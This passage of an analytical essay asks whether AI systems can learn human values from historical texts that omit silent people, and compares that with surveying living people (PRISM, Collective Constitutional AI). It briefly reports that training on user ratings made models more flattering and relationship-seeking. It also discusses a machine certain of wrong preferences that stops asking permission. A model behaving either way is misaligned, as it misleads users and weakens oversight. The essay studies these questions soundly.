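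The result depends heavily on the figure of 5%. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that enslaved people ran away because of a disease he named drapetomania. A learner that accepted his theory would expect runaways even among contented people. It would raise the 5% towards 80%, and at 80% the notices would make no difference to its conclusion. Russell's assumption of minimal rationality gives a good reason to reject the theory, since a person who risks a whipping to get away most probably wants to get away. But that assumption is part of the learner's model of human beings, and a learner that had built its model from the medical writing of Cartwright's circle might not apply it to everyone.

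The notices also contain little information about the people who stayed. Most of the people in them were young men, and a mother had far less chance of escaping with small children. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell stresses that people choose from few options, within a network of existing commitments, and that nobody can interpret their behaviour without knowing those options and commitments. A learner that knew how few options the mother had would not conclude from her staying that she was content.

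### Christine de Pizan's test

Four centuries before Anne Elliot doubted what men's books said about women, Christine de Pizan, a widow who supported her family in France by writing, described much the same problem in *The Book of the City of Ladies* (1405). Its narrator, also called Christine, picks up a satire on women by Matheolus and wonders why so many learned men agree with it. She compares their claims with her own character and with the women she knows, from princesses to women of the lower ranks, many of whom have confided in her, and finds that the claims do not fit. Even so, she decides that so many famous authors could hardly all be wrong, and she despairs at having been born a woman.

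Christine's narrator counts the authors as though each had investigated women for himself. Three ladies then appear to her, and one of them, Reason, tells her to trust what she knows. Reason also says that some men attack women because they are jealous, some because they are old and resent pleasures they can no longer enjoy, and some because they want to seem learned by repeating what they have read. In terms of the formula, these are claims about the selection model. If a jealous man would attack women whatever they were like, his book should leave the odds unchanged, and if twenty authors copied the same source, they should count as one author.

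These corrections would only have brought Christine back to an open mind. Evidence from outside the books, including what other women had told her in private, justified a more favourable conclusion. Anne says nobody can repeat such evidence without betraying a confidence. A machine with an excellent selection model but only the men's books to read would stop at the open mind. To get further, it would need documents that people wrote for other purposes, like the runaway notices, or testimony from women themselves. Christine's own book is now part of that testimony. But she moved in court circles, and her acquaintances were hardly representative of medieval women, so a learner would have to apply a selection model to her testimony as well.

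### How broad the prior has to be

A learner that reasons in these ways chooses among hypotheses it already has. In the podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Russell whether a machine that kept updating would grow more certain and harder to persuade. Russell replied that a Bayesian learner reaches certainty only when it is correct, unless its designers made certain mistakes in setting up the problem. To avoid those mistakes, he said, they must give it a prior broad enough to cover every possible human preference structure, which he conceded is "a tall order".

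The condition is needed because the formula multiplies the prior by other numbers, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the machine reads. For example, 20% of group B approve of the practice, but the learner might consider only two possibilities, 60% and 80%. Of the 50 texts from B, 40 object and 10 approve. Each objection doubles the odds on 60%, and each approval multiplies them by 0.75. If the odds were even at the start, they end at about 62 billion to one in favour of 60%. The learner is almost certain of a figure three times the true one, and more texts from B in the same proportions would make it more certain.

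Such a mistake would also weaken the safety case for Russell's scheme, in which a machine asks permission because it is unsure what people want. A machine that was certain of the wrong figure would stop asking. Russell told Carroll that people might not mind if a machine with correct beliefs stopped asking. Such a machine would resemble Jeeves in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what Bertie Wooster wants better than Bertie does.

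Russell thinks a machine is very unlikely to come close to certainty about human preferences in any finite time. One reason is that people have never had occasion to express some of their preferences. Philosophers and economists have written books about what people need, he says, but none of them records what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it. People are also unsure of their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to be near, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. These are good reasons for a machine to remain uncertain, but it won't remain so if its prior rules out the preferences it doesn't know about.

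In the example, a designer could easily fix the prior by admitting every percentage from 0 to 100. Listing everything a person might want is much harder. Russell suggests that a machine could build its general prior from books. If it took its list of possible wants from them, it could miss anything the writers never imagined a maid or a field hand might care about. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because employers wrote at length about their own wish for rest, money and respect. A learner that assumed servants could want the same things would already have many of the right hypotheses.

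A careful learner can sometimes detect that a hypothesis is missing. If 60% of B approved, about 30 of the 50 texts should express approval. Only 10 do, which is far too few to be chance, so the learner has reason to look for other explanations. But it can make this check only because members of B wrote those 50 texts. If they had written nothing, and no one else had left evidence like the runaway notices, the learner could keep the wrong figure indefinitely without finding a text that contradicted it.

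## The view that text cannot show what silent people wanted

Even a large number of texts from a group can mislead a careful reader if members who held a particular opinion were more likely to leave them. A maid who admired her employers could say so in a letter that they might keep, while a maid who despised them had good reason not to write it down, and nobody in the house was likely to keep the letter if she did. A learner that gave maids' letters extra weight to make up for their small number would also give extra weight to admiration. On this view, such selection was common, and no machine that has only a society's texts can learn what many of its people wanted.

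### When leaving a text depends on the opinion in it

Reweighting assumes that within a group, people's chance of leaving a text does not depend on their opinions. Statisticians call data missing at random when an assumption of this kind holds, and missing not at random when it fails. The assumption often fails today. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites research showing that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write product reviews, and that the people who earn least and most are the least likely to answer earnings surveys.

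In the invented example of groups A and B, B makes up 90% of the people, 20% of its members approve of a practice, and its approvers and objectors were equally likely to leave a text. Suppose instead that B's approvers were nine times as likely as its objectors to leave one. Of every 100 members of B, 20 approve and 80 object, so the ratio of approving to objecting texts is 180 (20 × 9) to 80, and 69% of B's texts express approval. Reweighting then puts approval in the whole population at 70% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.69), when the true figure is 26%. A plain count of the texts gives 79%, so reweighting reduces the error only from 53 points to 44.

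A learner would have little reason to suspect anything, because the hypothesis that 69% of B approve predicts the texts perfectly.

### Two explanations for the same texts

Let p be the share of B that approves. If approvers leave a text with probability a and objectors with probability b, then out of N people the approving texts number N × p × a and the objecting texts N × (1 − p) × b. Dividing one by the other gives

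odds of approval in the texts = p / (1 − p) × a / b

The first factor is the true odds of approval. The second is the recording ratio, which is how many times likelier approvers were than objectors to leave a text. The learner can observe only the product of the two. In the example the product is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which corresponds to 69%, but many other pairs of numbers also multiply to 2.25:

| True approval in B | Recording ratio | Approval in B's texts |
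|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 69% |
| 69% | 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% |
| 5% | 43 | 69% |

"69% approve, and nobody suppressed anything" therefore fits the texts exactly as well as "20% approve, with ninefold suppression of objections". On either hypothesis the next text from B approves with a probability of 0.69, so reading it multiplies the odds between them by one. After a million such texts the learner has the same odds as before it began. This is non-identifiability. (Armstrong and Mindermann proved a related theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour.)

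More text makes matters worse in one respect, because the learner's estimate looks more precise. The standard error of the 70% estimate falls from about 6 points with 1,000 texts to 0.6 points with 100,000, but the estimate is still 44 points above the true figure of 26%. The economist Charles Manski (2026) stresses the difference between these two kinds of error in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Sampling error disappears as a sample grows, but an identification problem would remain even if the sample were infinite, and only better data can reduce it.

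Knowing how many people left no text helps little. Suppose the learner has a census and finds that 2% of B left a text. About 1.4% of B then approves in writing and 0.6% objects in writing. Without suppression, 2% of approvers and 2% of objectors left texts. With ninefold suppression, about 7% of approvers and 0.8% of objectors did. The learner has two observed numbers and three unknowns (p, a and b), so it cannot solve for any of them. Chen and colleagues prove this more generally for ratings with any number of levels.

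### How wide the range is

Manski shows how to calculate what the data establish with no assumption at all about the missing people. For group B,

approval in B = (approval among those who left texts × 0.02) + (approval among the rest × 0.98)

The only unknown on the right is approval among the silent members, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If none of them approve, the total is 0.69 × 0.02, or about 1%. If they all do, it is about 99%. These worst-case bounds always differ by the share of people who are missing, here 98 percentage points. For the whole population, including A, the range is 9% to 97%.

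Many statisticians have found worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried them in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers, then gave them up because the results were often very conservative. Survey designers mostly use weights that treat people who did not respond as missing at random, an assumption that *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls implausible for voluntary surveys.

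Manski replies that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He wants researchers to start with the widest range, then state which assumption narrows it and by how much. By that standard, a learner's report of 70% in the example depends on the assumption that the silent members of B resembled those who wrote.

Some AI researchers already rely on a belief of this kind. Qiu and colleagues call the models they trained on each century's texts "historical human proxies". At best, such a model stands in for the people of that century who left texts. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Chronologic*, a test of how well language models represent the past, that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds.

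### Deference in public

How strong selection on opinion was in practice is a historical question. The political scientist James C. Scott studied one form of it while living in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s. Landowners there had begun to use combine harvesters, and poor villagers lost the wages they had earned by harvesting by hand. The villagers tried to stop the machines and failed, and afterward they said that nothing came of trying. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), Scott writes that they certainly had to adapt, but "this hardly implies approval". He thinks pragmatic resignation is the normal attitude of subordinate classes, except in rare periods when a political opening gives them some hope of change.

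In a later book, Scott distinguished a public transcript, which is how subordinates speak and act in front of the powerful, from a hidden transcript, which is what they say among themselves. The public transcript is much more likely to survive, since the powerful wrote, commissioned or could read most documents. Scott looks for the hidden one partly in fiction. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) notes his use of George Eliot's Mrs Poyser, the wife of a tenant farmer in *Adam Bede*, who finally tells the squire to his face what she thinks of him. Scott counts the scene as evidence because he considers Eliot a good observer of rural society, though it remains a novelist's account of what a farmer's wife might have said.

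Subordinates also resist silently, by working slowly or stealing grain. Scott thinks observers nearly always overlook this resistance because nobody openly declares it. An AI system might detect it in employers' complaints that their labourers were lazy and dishonest. But employers could also have made those complaints out of prejudice, or because their labourers were ill and underfed.

Marxist writers have often held that poor people sincerely adopt the ideas of their rulers, and some people may come to prefer what they cannot change. Scott argues that this does not explain most deference. The dispute resembles the one in the example, where either the labourers approved and felt free to say so, or few of them approved and the others kept quiet. A pile of deferential letters fits both hypotheses. Scott's evidence came from living beside the people he was writing about.

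Selection on opinion can continue long after a person has written or spoken. The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the past*, argues that power silences some voices at every stage of making history, sometimes unintentionally. Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020), an essay on the book, quotes his four stages: people make sources, assemble them into archives, retrieve facts from the archives to make narratives, and decide in retrospect what was significant. A machine that reads whole archives could avoid some of the choices historians made in the last two stages, but it could not recover a petition that nobody wrote down, or one that an estate's archivist threw away while keeping the account books.

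A text has to pass through four filters between people and the machine (writing, printing, survival and digitisation), so small preferences at each one multiply. If approving texts were 1.73 times as likely as objecting ones to pass each filter, the overall recording ratio would be 1.73 to the fourth power, or about nine. Suppression could therefore reach the level in the example without any censorship.

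### The interviews of the 1930s

Historians can rarely measure how far people's words depended on who was listening. One exception comes from the United States, where the Federal Writers' Project, a government programme for unemployed writers, interviewed more than 2,300 formerly enslaved people between 1936 and 1938. Most of the interviewers were white, but some were Black, so researchers can compare the answers. Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* gives results from the historian Paul Escott, who also included earlier interviews by Fisk University:

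| Answer | White interviewer | Black interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their food as good | 72% | 46% |
| Expressed unfavourable attitudes to former masters | 26% | 39% |

The interviewees were old, mostly very poor, and living under segregation. Some of the white interviewers came from families that had owned slaves, and some interviewees hoped the interviewers could get them government help. Mississippi History Now's *WPA Slave Narratives* recounts that Liza McGhee, who was 90, told an interviewer in Mississippi that she did not want to say anything that would get her "in bondage again". According to NCpedia, Cornelia Andrews denied ever being beaten until her daughter told her to show the interviewer her scars.

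The odds corresponding to 39% are about 1.8 times those corresponding to 26%. If interviewers of both races met similar people and wrote down what they heard, this ratio measures how much more people held back criticism of masters with white interviewers than with Black ones. It does not measure how much more they held back with white interviewers than with their own families, and that difference could be much larger.

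Kambhampati (2018) looked for the same effect in a Yale undergraduate thesis, *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, by counting words in 1,463 of the interviews. Words for whipping appear an average of 1.15 times per interview when the interviewer was Black and 0.41 times when the interviewer was white. The thesis describes these figures as adjusted for length, but they match simple counts per interview (330 uses in 286 interviews, for example), and the Black interviewers' transcripts were 38% longer. After dividing by average length, the rate is still twice as high in the Black interviewers' transcripts, at about 1.1 uses per thousand words compared with 0.55.

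The difference is even larger in Arkansas alone, at 2.46 uses against 0.29, but that would mean 396 uses in the Black interviewers' transcripts there. This is more than the 330 for all the states together, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Kambhampati also points out that Black interviewers did most of the work in some states and none in others, so part of the difference may come from where people lived. The Black interviewers may also have written down more of what they heard. An attempt to score how favourably people spoke of their masters found no significant difference.

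Editors then filtered the archive by opinion, removing some of what people had been willing to say. The historian George Rawick compared early drafts of the Texas interviews with the versions the state office sent to Washington. The Library of Congress notes that most of the deleted material conflicted with white ideas of proper race relations.

Fewer than 2% of the formerly enslaved people then living gave an interview, so the 2% in the example is plausible. Most interviewees lived in towns, although most Black people over 85 lived in the countryside. But some readers have taken the collection at face value. In 1998 the North Carolina branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, challenged a community-college course taught by members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, who had concluded from the interviews that 70% of enslaved people were satisfied with their lives.

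The distortion varied by topic. Herman Lantz found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected the interviewees' overall reports of family relationships. A learner could therefore reasonably trust the same transcript more about a man's brothers and sisters than about his master. But it would have learned this by comparing interviewers, which most collections of old texts do not allow.

### Experiences without a name

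The calculations so far assume that people could put their objection into words. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), discusses experiences for which a society has no shared concept, partly because the people who have them take little part in shaping its vocabulary. She calls the resulting disadvantage hermeneutical injustice. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until the 1970s. A senior colleague repeatedly molested her, the stress made her ill, and she resigned after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to explain why she had left. She gave personal reasons, and the office turned her down. In 1975 a group of women in Ithaca, planning to speak out about experiences like hers, settled on the term "sexual harassment".

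A machine that counted the women who had used the term "sexual harassment" to object to it before then would have found practically none. It might do better by looking for descriptions of what happened, since Wood herself could describe what the man had done. Once a reader has the concept, a letter in which a young woman abruptly leaves a good post, or warns her sister about an employer, may be recognisable as evidence. This approach depends on someone having formed the concept by the time the machine reads the letter. Otherwise, the machine would have to find the pattern in the letters itself.

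### What other evidence adds

The formal argument concerns texts that have passed through one unknown filter. People who think the problem is manageable reply that a learner usually knows something about the filter, and may have evidence about silent people that did not pass through it. This reply is mathematically correct, but each kind of evidence narrows the range of what silent people might have wanted only when combined with an assumption.

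Censorship laws help indicate whether the recording ratio is above or below one. If a government punished objections and never punished approval, approvers were presumably at least as likely as objectors to leave a text. The ratio is then at least one, so approval in B can be no higher than the 69% in its texts, and the range shrinks from 1–99% to 1–69%. To narrow it further, the learner has to judge how well the censorship worked. If it could establish that the ratio was between 2 and 20, the range would be 10–53%. The text of a law is poor evidence for this, since governments hardly enforce some laws, and people may silence themselves where there is no law at all.

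Even the wider of these ranges, 1–69%, can be enough to act on. Manski recommends the minimax regret rule, which selects the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a machine must advise whether to keep or end the practice for B, with the goal of satisfying as many members as possible. If true approval is 1%, keeping the practice satisfies 1% of members when ending it would satisfy 99%, a shortfall of 98 points. If true approval is 69%, ending it satisfies 31% when keeping it would satisfy 69%, a shortfall of 38 points. The rule therefore favours ending the practice, although the true approval rate is still very uncertain. With the original range of 1–99%, the two worst shortfalls are almost the same and the rule gives practically no guidance.

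Censorship also varied between places. Suppose that in a neighbouring province with free presses and good schools, half of B left texts, and 20% of those writers approved. The worst-case range there is 10–60%. If B's approval rate was the same in both provinces, that range also applies to the censored one, which rules out 69%. Manski calls this an intersection bound and illustrates it with patients of different doctors. The bound would be unreliable if objectors had moved to the freer province, or if that province was freer because more of its people objected.

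Revolts provide evidence that texts do not, because people who cannot write can join them. In 1790 La Barre, a French colonist in Saint-Domingue, wrote to his wife that the enslaved people there were calm and obedient and that a revolt was impossible. The uprising that became the Haitian Revolution began in August 1791. If 40% of B joined a revolt against a practice, and everyone who joined objected to the practice, at most 60% of B can approve of it, whatever the texts contain. But some people join because their neighbours force them to, and once rebels hold a district, their opponents have reason to keep quiet.

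The absence of a revolt is much weaker evidence, because people who expect to lose seldom start one. *Thought Provokers* quotes Scott's description of the "rare moments of political electricity" when people speak the hidden transcript openly, often for the first time in memory.

Flight left traces in runaway notices, and also in registers that covered people who never wrote anything. The method of Chen and colleagues shows how a second trace of this sort can help. Suppose that 10% of the approvers in B who left texts later moved away, and 40% of the objectors did. If silent approvers and objectors moved at the same rates, then

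share of silent people who moved = 0.1 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

where p is now approval among the silent, who make up nearly all of B. If a tax register shows that 34% of them moved, p is 20%. Had 69% approved, only about 19% would have moved. The register therefore separates two hypotheses that no quantity of texts could.

The calculation requires that, among people of the same opinion, moving away did not affect the chance of leaving a text. Frederick Douglass published the story of his enslavement in 1845, seven years after he escaped, and could hardly have published it while still enslaved. If moving made objectors more likely to write, the objectors who wrote had moved more often than those who stayed silent. If only 35% of the silent objectors had moved, instead of 40%, the same register would imply that 4% approved, not 20%. Chen and colleagues say that texts and registers of this kind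 cannot directly test the assumption, and they provide a way to widen the range according to how wrong it might be.

In the paper's experiments on customer-service conversations, a second trace made the ranges about 89% narrower. Customers who gave no rating had still left a conversation, and a language model could use it to judge how well the service had gone. A farm labourer may have left only a name in a parish register, which is much weaker evidence of what they wanted.

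Court records contain the words of many people who could not write, and these records are often biased toward dissent. Historians know the ideas of Menocchio, a sixteenth-century miller from Friuli who thought that the world had formed out of chaos like cheese out of milk, because the Inquisition tried him twice and kept the transcripts. It had no reason to investigate millers who agreed with their priests. If printed books over-represent approval and heresy trials over-represent dissent, the true share of people who approved lies between the shares found in the two sources. A learner could use those shares as limits, provided that it was right about the direction of each bias and that frightened defendants did not simply say what the judges wanted.

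People writing private diaries don't have to fear an audience, at least while the diaries stay private, but few people could keep a diary, and whether it survived could depend on what it said. Anne Lister, a Yorkshire landowner who died in 1840, recorded her love affairs with women in code. When a descendant and his friend deciphered the passages later in the century, the friend advised burning the diaries. The descendant hid them behind a panel instead, so they can still be read, but nobody knows how many similar diaries were burned.

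A learner can also start by assuming that people everywhere need much the same things. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, proposes that AI systems should define human values by the moral intuitions that evolution gave to everyone. Such a prior has the most influence where texts cannot distinguish between explanations. "69% and no suppression" and "20% and ninefold suppression" predict the same texts, so reading those texts does not change the learner's odds between the two. If it starts at nine to one that most people object to beatings, it ends at nine to one that the contented letters hide a great deal of suppression. That seems reasonable for beatings, but the conclusion comes entirely from the prior, and the letters could not correct the prior if it were wrong.

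The source of the prior therefore matters. A learner that took its idea of basic needs from the same books might conclude, as many of their authors did, that servants and slaves needed less than other people. Biology is a more independent source, though the essay concedes that evolutionary hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. It also says that shared intuitions settle only some questions. People firmly reject killing everyone and favour fairness, but they disagree about much else, and a great many sets of values fit the intuitions they share. Such a prior can support the conclusion that a farm labourer of the 1840s did not want his children to go hungry, but it gives little help in deciding whether he would have preferred shorter hours, a vote or a plot of his own.

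## The view that living people must be asked

On this view, an AI system should ask living people what they value, because the values it acts on should come from people who can answer for themselves. It could ask farm labourers today what they want, but it cannot ask those of the 1840s whether they wanted shorter hours or a vote. Text can supply a starting guess and help decide what to ask. Supporters argue that asking gives more accurate results, and that people have a claim to speak for themselves even where a machine could predict what they would say.

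### Breaking the tie

No number of texts could show whether 69% or 20% of the invented group B approved of the practice. Now suppose the members of B are alive, and a researcher picks ten at random and asks each of them in private. Eight object and two approve. The odds on 20% are then multiplied by

(0.80 / 0.31)⁸ × (0.20 / 0.69)² ≈ 165

Ten answers achieve this because the researcher chose whom to ask without regard to anyone's opinion. Living people can also correct a misunderstanding, and say when a question is confusing or none of the answers fits.

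The calculation assumes that people answer frankly. The interviews of the 1930s show that they may not, but a researcher who suspects such an effect today can measure it by sending different interviewers to similar people.

### A claim to be asked

In the passage that Gardels reprints, Russell says that a machine should treat its predictions of what each person would prefer as highly uncertain and incomplete. Such a machine would ask often, so in practice his proposal and this view overlap a good deal. They differ over what should happen once the machine is sure. Jeeves knows what Bertie Wooster wants without asking, but under the argument from standing, Bertie should still have a say. Similarly, citizens keep their votes even when pollsters can forecast the result. Voting lets people abstain or change their minds on the day, and gives them some responsibility for the outcome, while having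 a machine predict their votes does not.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describing participation as a form of justice. They point out that people whose writing is in training data take part involuntarily, and that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

Some evidence suggests that people care about taking part as well as about accuracy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people in the United States help divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then argue for them, or gave an interview to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented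 them and 6.1 when the single model wrote the policy. How accurately people thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of the gap between the first two scores.

This result fits the argument from standing, but people may have just enjoyed the conversation. They did not rate speaking for themselves as significantly fairer than having an agent speak for them, and wanting to take part does not establish a right to do so. Another finding supports the argument from accuracy. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a discussion, compared with 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. A perfect forecast of what people think now could therefore miss what they would think after arguing about it, although the difference between the two averages is small.

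A practical objection is that nobody has time to answer every question an AI system might generate. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could stand in for people on technical subjects, or when the discussion depends on confidential information. This seems compatible with the argument from standing if people appoint their own agents and can dismiss them. The argument is harder to reconcile with using a model to predict what people want without their permission.

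### Asking what people want from AI

Developers have long used human judgements to train language models, but these have often come from small groups. The HH dataset, for example, relied on 115 annotators. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for a newer dataset, PRISM. Participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

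The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. The researchers also let random groups of 100 people choose one model for everyone in the American sample. Groups of white people chose at least as well for the whole sample, on average, as representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

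What people can reveal also depends on the answers they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, they offered answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country. By contrast, 21 language models answering in English almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

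If such a model writes all the answers, a religious participant may have only secular ones to choose from. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on choices among PRISM's original answers. The models barely moved towards any of the values they were meant to learn. Training worked far better with choices among four answers that a single model had written after being told to represent diverse values. Another language model made the choices in this test, so the results show what a model could learn from each set of answers, not what people prefer. The team then used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

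*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of PRISM's original participants, from 52 countries, two years later. Without knowing which model was which, participants preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to a generic one. Surprisingly, a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everybody's. Perhaps people want much the same from a chatbot, or perhaps the answers they rated in PRISM were too alike to reveal how their preferences differ.

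Participants also said they preferred being asked about their preferences to having them inferred from demographics or chat history. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the participants, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly.

### Public input to constitutions

Some developers write down principles for a model's behaviour and use them in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, in which the public supplied the principles. A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

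group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Multiplying the two groups' levels of support favors statements that are popular in both. Suppose one group contains 65% of the voters and the other 35%. If 99% of the larger group and 68% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.67. A statement that 86% of each group supports is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off in the experiment was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. But the formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, so a small minority scattered across both groups would get no protection.

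Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two performed equally well on language and mathematics tests.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which opinions might differ. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the participants' responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

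This falls well short of letting the public decide. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to the essay, the answer to "who decides?" is Anthropic. Anthropic has since described conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, which it hopes might inform the constitution. These people may give excellent advice, but they do not represent everyone the model affects.

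### Keeping disagreement

A constitution built from points of consensus leaves out whatever people disagree about. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that respect such disagreements. Sorensen (2025) argues in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that most earlier work treated human preferences as if everyone shared them.

Suppose 60% of people want a secular answer when they mention a bereavement and 40% want a religious one. If developers pool everyone's choices and train a model to give the most popular answer, it will give the secular one every time, and 40% of people will never get the answer they want. A pluralistic model could describe both kinds of comfort, adapt to the person, or give each answer as often as people prefer it.

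These methods suit different purposes. Giving the answers at random in a 60:40 ratio would satisfy only 52% of people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always sided with the majority, but it makes more sense when a researcher wants a picture of opinion in a population. Adapting to each person could satisfy nearly everyone if the model finds out what they want, and the simplest way to do that is to ask them.

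Adaptation can't settle a decision that applies to everybody, such as how to divide a public budget. Russell tells Gardels that conflicting preferences require trade-offs whoever makes the choice, whether an AI system or the United Nations. People could discuss the matter first, but discussion may weaken support for a minority's position. Sharoff describes an experiment with 5,734 UK residents in which a language model drafted statements for groups that disagreed. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and the drafts mentioned dissenting views, but opinion tended to move towards the majority. It is hard to tell from such a shift whether the majority had better arguments or just more people. Recording opinions before and after the discussion would at least document the original disagreement.

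### Who is missing, and who chooses the questions

The people who answer these surveys are not typical either. PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Four of the studies recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research: PRISM, PRISM-X, the experiment with agents, and *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which had 101 people assess principles for AI. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter's effect would be small, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But a model's behaviour may also affect the 42% who had not.

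Online studies miss people without internet access, many of whom belong to groups that also left few texts. A consultation can also miss people because of their opinions. Sharoff reports a study of 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A company that consulted the public through a chatbot would therefore tend to miss the people who most dislike chatbots, much as an archive of maids' letters tends to leave out those who despised their employers.

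Some people cannot answer. PRISM admitted only adults, so children had no say. The dead left only text and other traces, and their descendants can describe them but cannot answer on their behalf. People not yet born have left nothing. Wales has had a commissioner to represent future generations since 2016, but the commissioner has to guess what they will want. If the argument from standing is right, developers should avoid fixing a system's values permanently, so that people born later can change them.

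A survey's designers also influence its results. Huang and colleagues wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and moderators reduced the full set to 275. For example, they removed the demand that an AI report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. This was sensible for training, but it also removed a view about what an AI ought to do. When agents represent people, designers must also choose the agents' instructions. In simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write at length or be less cooperative.

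People may answer hastily even when the question is good. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examines the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an AI. These averaged 40 words, and the paper treats them as "top of mind" preferences. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People favored these traits in short conversations but might come to regret them.

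### Repairing a survey

Supporters of asking can reply that researchers are able to measure and repair the skew in a survey, which historians often cannot do with an archive. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 members of group B at random. Only 600 answer, and 20% of them approve of the practice. If nothing is known about the other 400, approval among all 1,000 could be anything from 12% to 52%. That is already much narrower than the archive's range of 1–99%. The researcher then visits 100 of the 400, also chosen at random, and finds that half of them approve. The estimate becomes

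(0.6 × 0.20) + (0.4 × 0.50) = 32%

The researcher found that people who approved were less likely to answer, and corrected for this. A historian can't visit a random hundred of the servants who left no letters, but may find a tax register that serves a similar purpose, if one has survived.

The reply is less convincing for the surveys that AI developers have run. People who sign up to a research platform are volunteers, and researchers cannot visit those who never joined because there is no list of them. Kirk and colleagues compared their British and American samples with census data, found some skew and could only partly correct it. Weighting by age, sex and ethnicity also doesn't correct for differences within those groups, so a sample could match the census on every demographic measure and still contain the wrong mix of opinions. Sorensen found that grouping people by the values behind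 their judgements predicted their answers far better than demographic groups of the same size did.

Finding those opinions would require inviting people at random, including people who are offline, and following up with those who do not reply. The World Values Survey, from which Zhang and colleagues took their two main dimensions of values, conducts most of its interviews face to face, often in people's homes. These interviews cost far more per answer than an online platform, but they can reach people who have never used a chatbot and may never write anything that a model could learn from.

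## Which values the learner should be looking for

A learner that "corrects" biased texts needs a standard to correct them towards, and people who agree that the written record is biased can disagree about the standard. An interviewer who asks people in private what they value also has to decide what to make of the answers, because some people repeat what their parents taught them and others are mistaken about the facts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they use AI, argues that if preferences exist at several levels, it is unclear which level a system should treat as authoritative.

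A married couple in England in 1850 might both say that wives should not own property. The law at the time gave a husband his wife's money and movable goods when they married, and any wages she earned later. A learner that reads the couple's letters could be looking for any of three things.

The learner could look for the values people professed and lived by in their own circumstances. By this standard, both spouses oppose wives owning property. The learner may need to give wives' texts extra weight because so few survive, but this wouldn't change the result when husband and wife agree.

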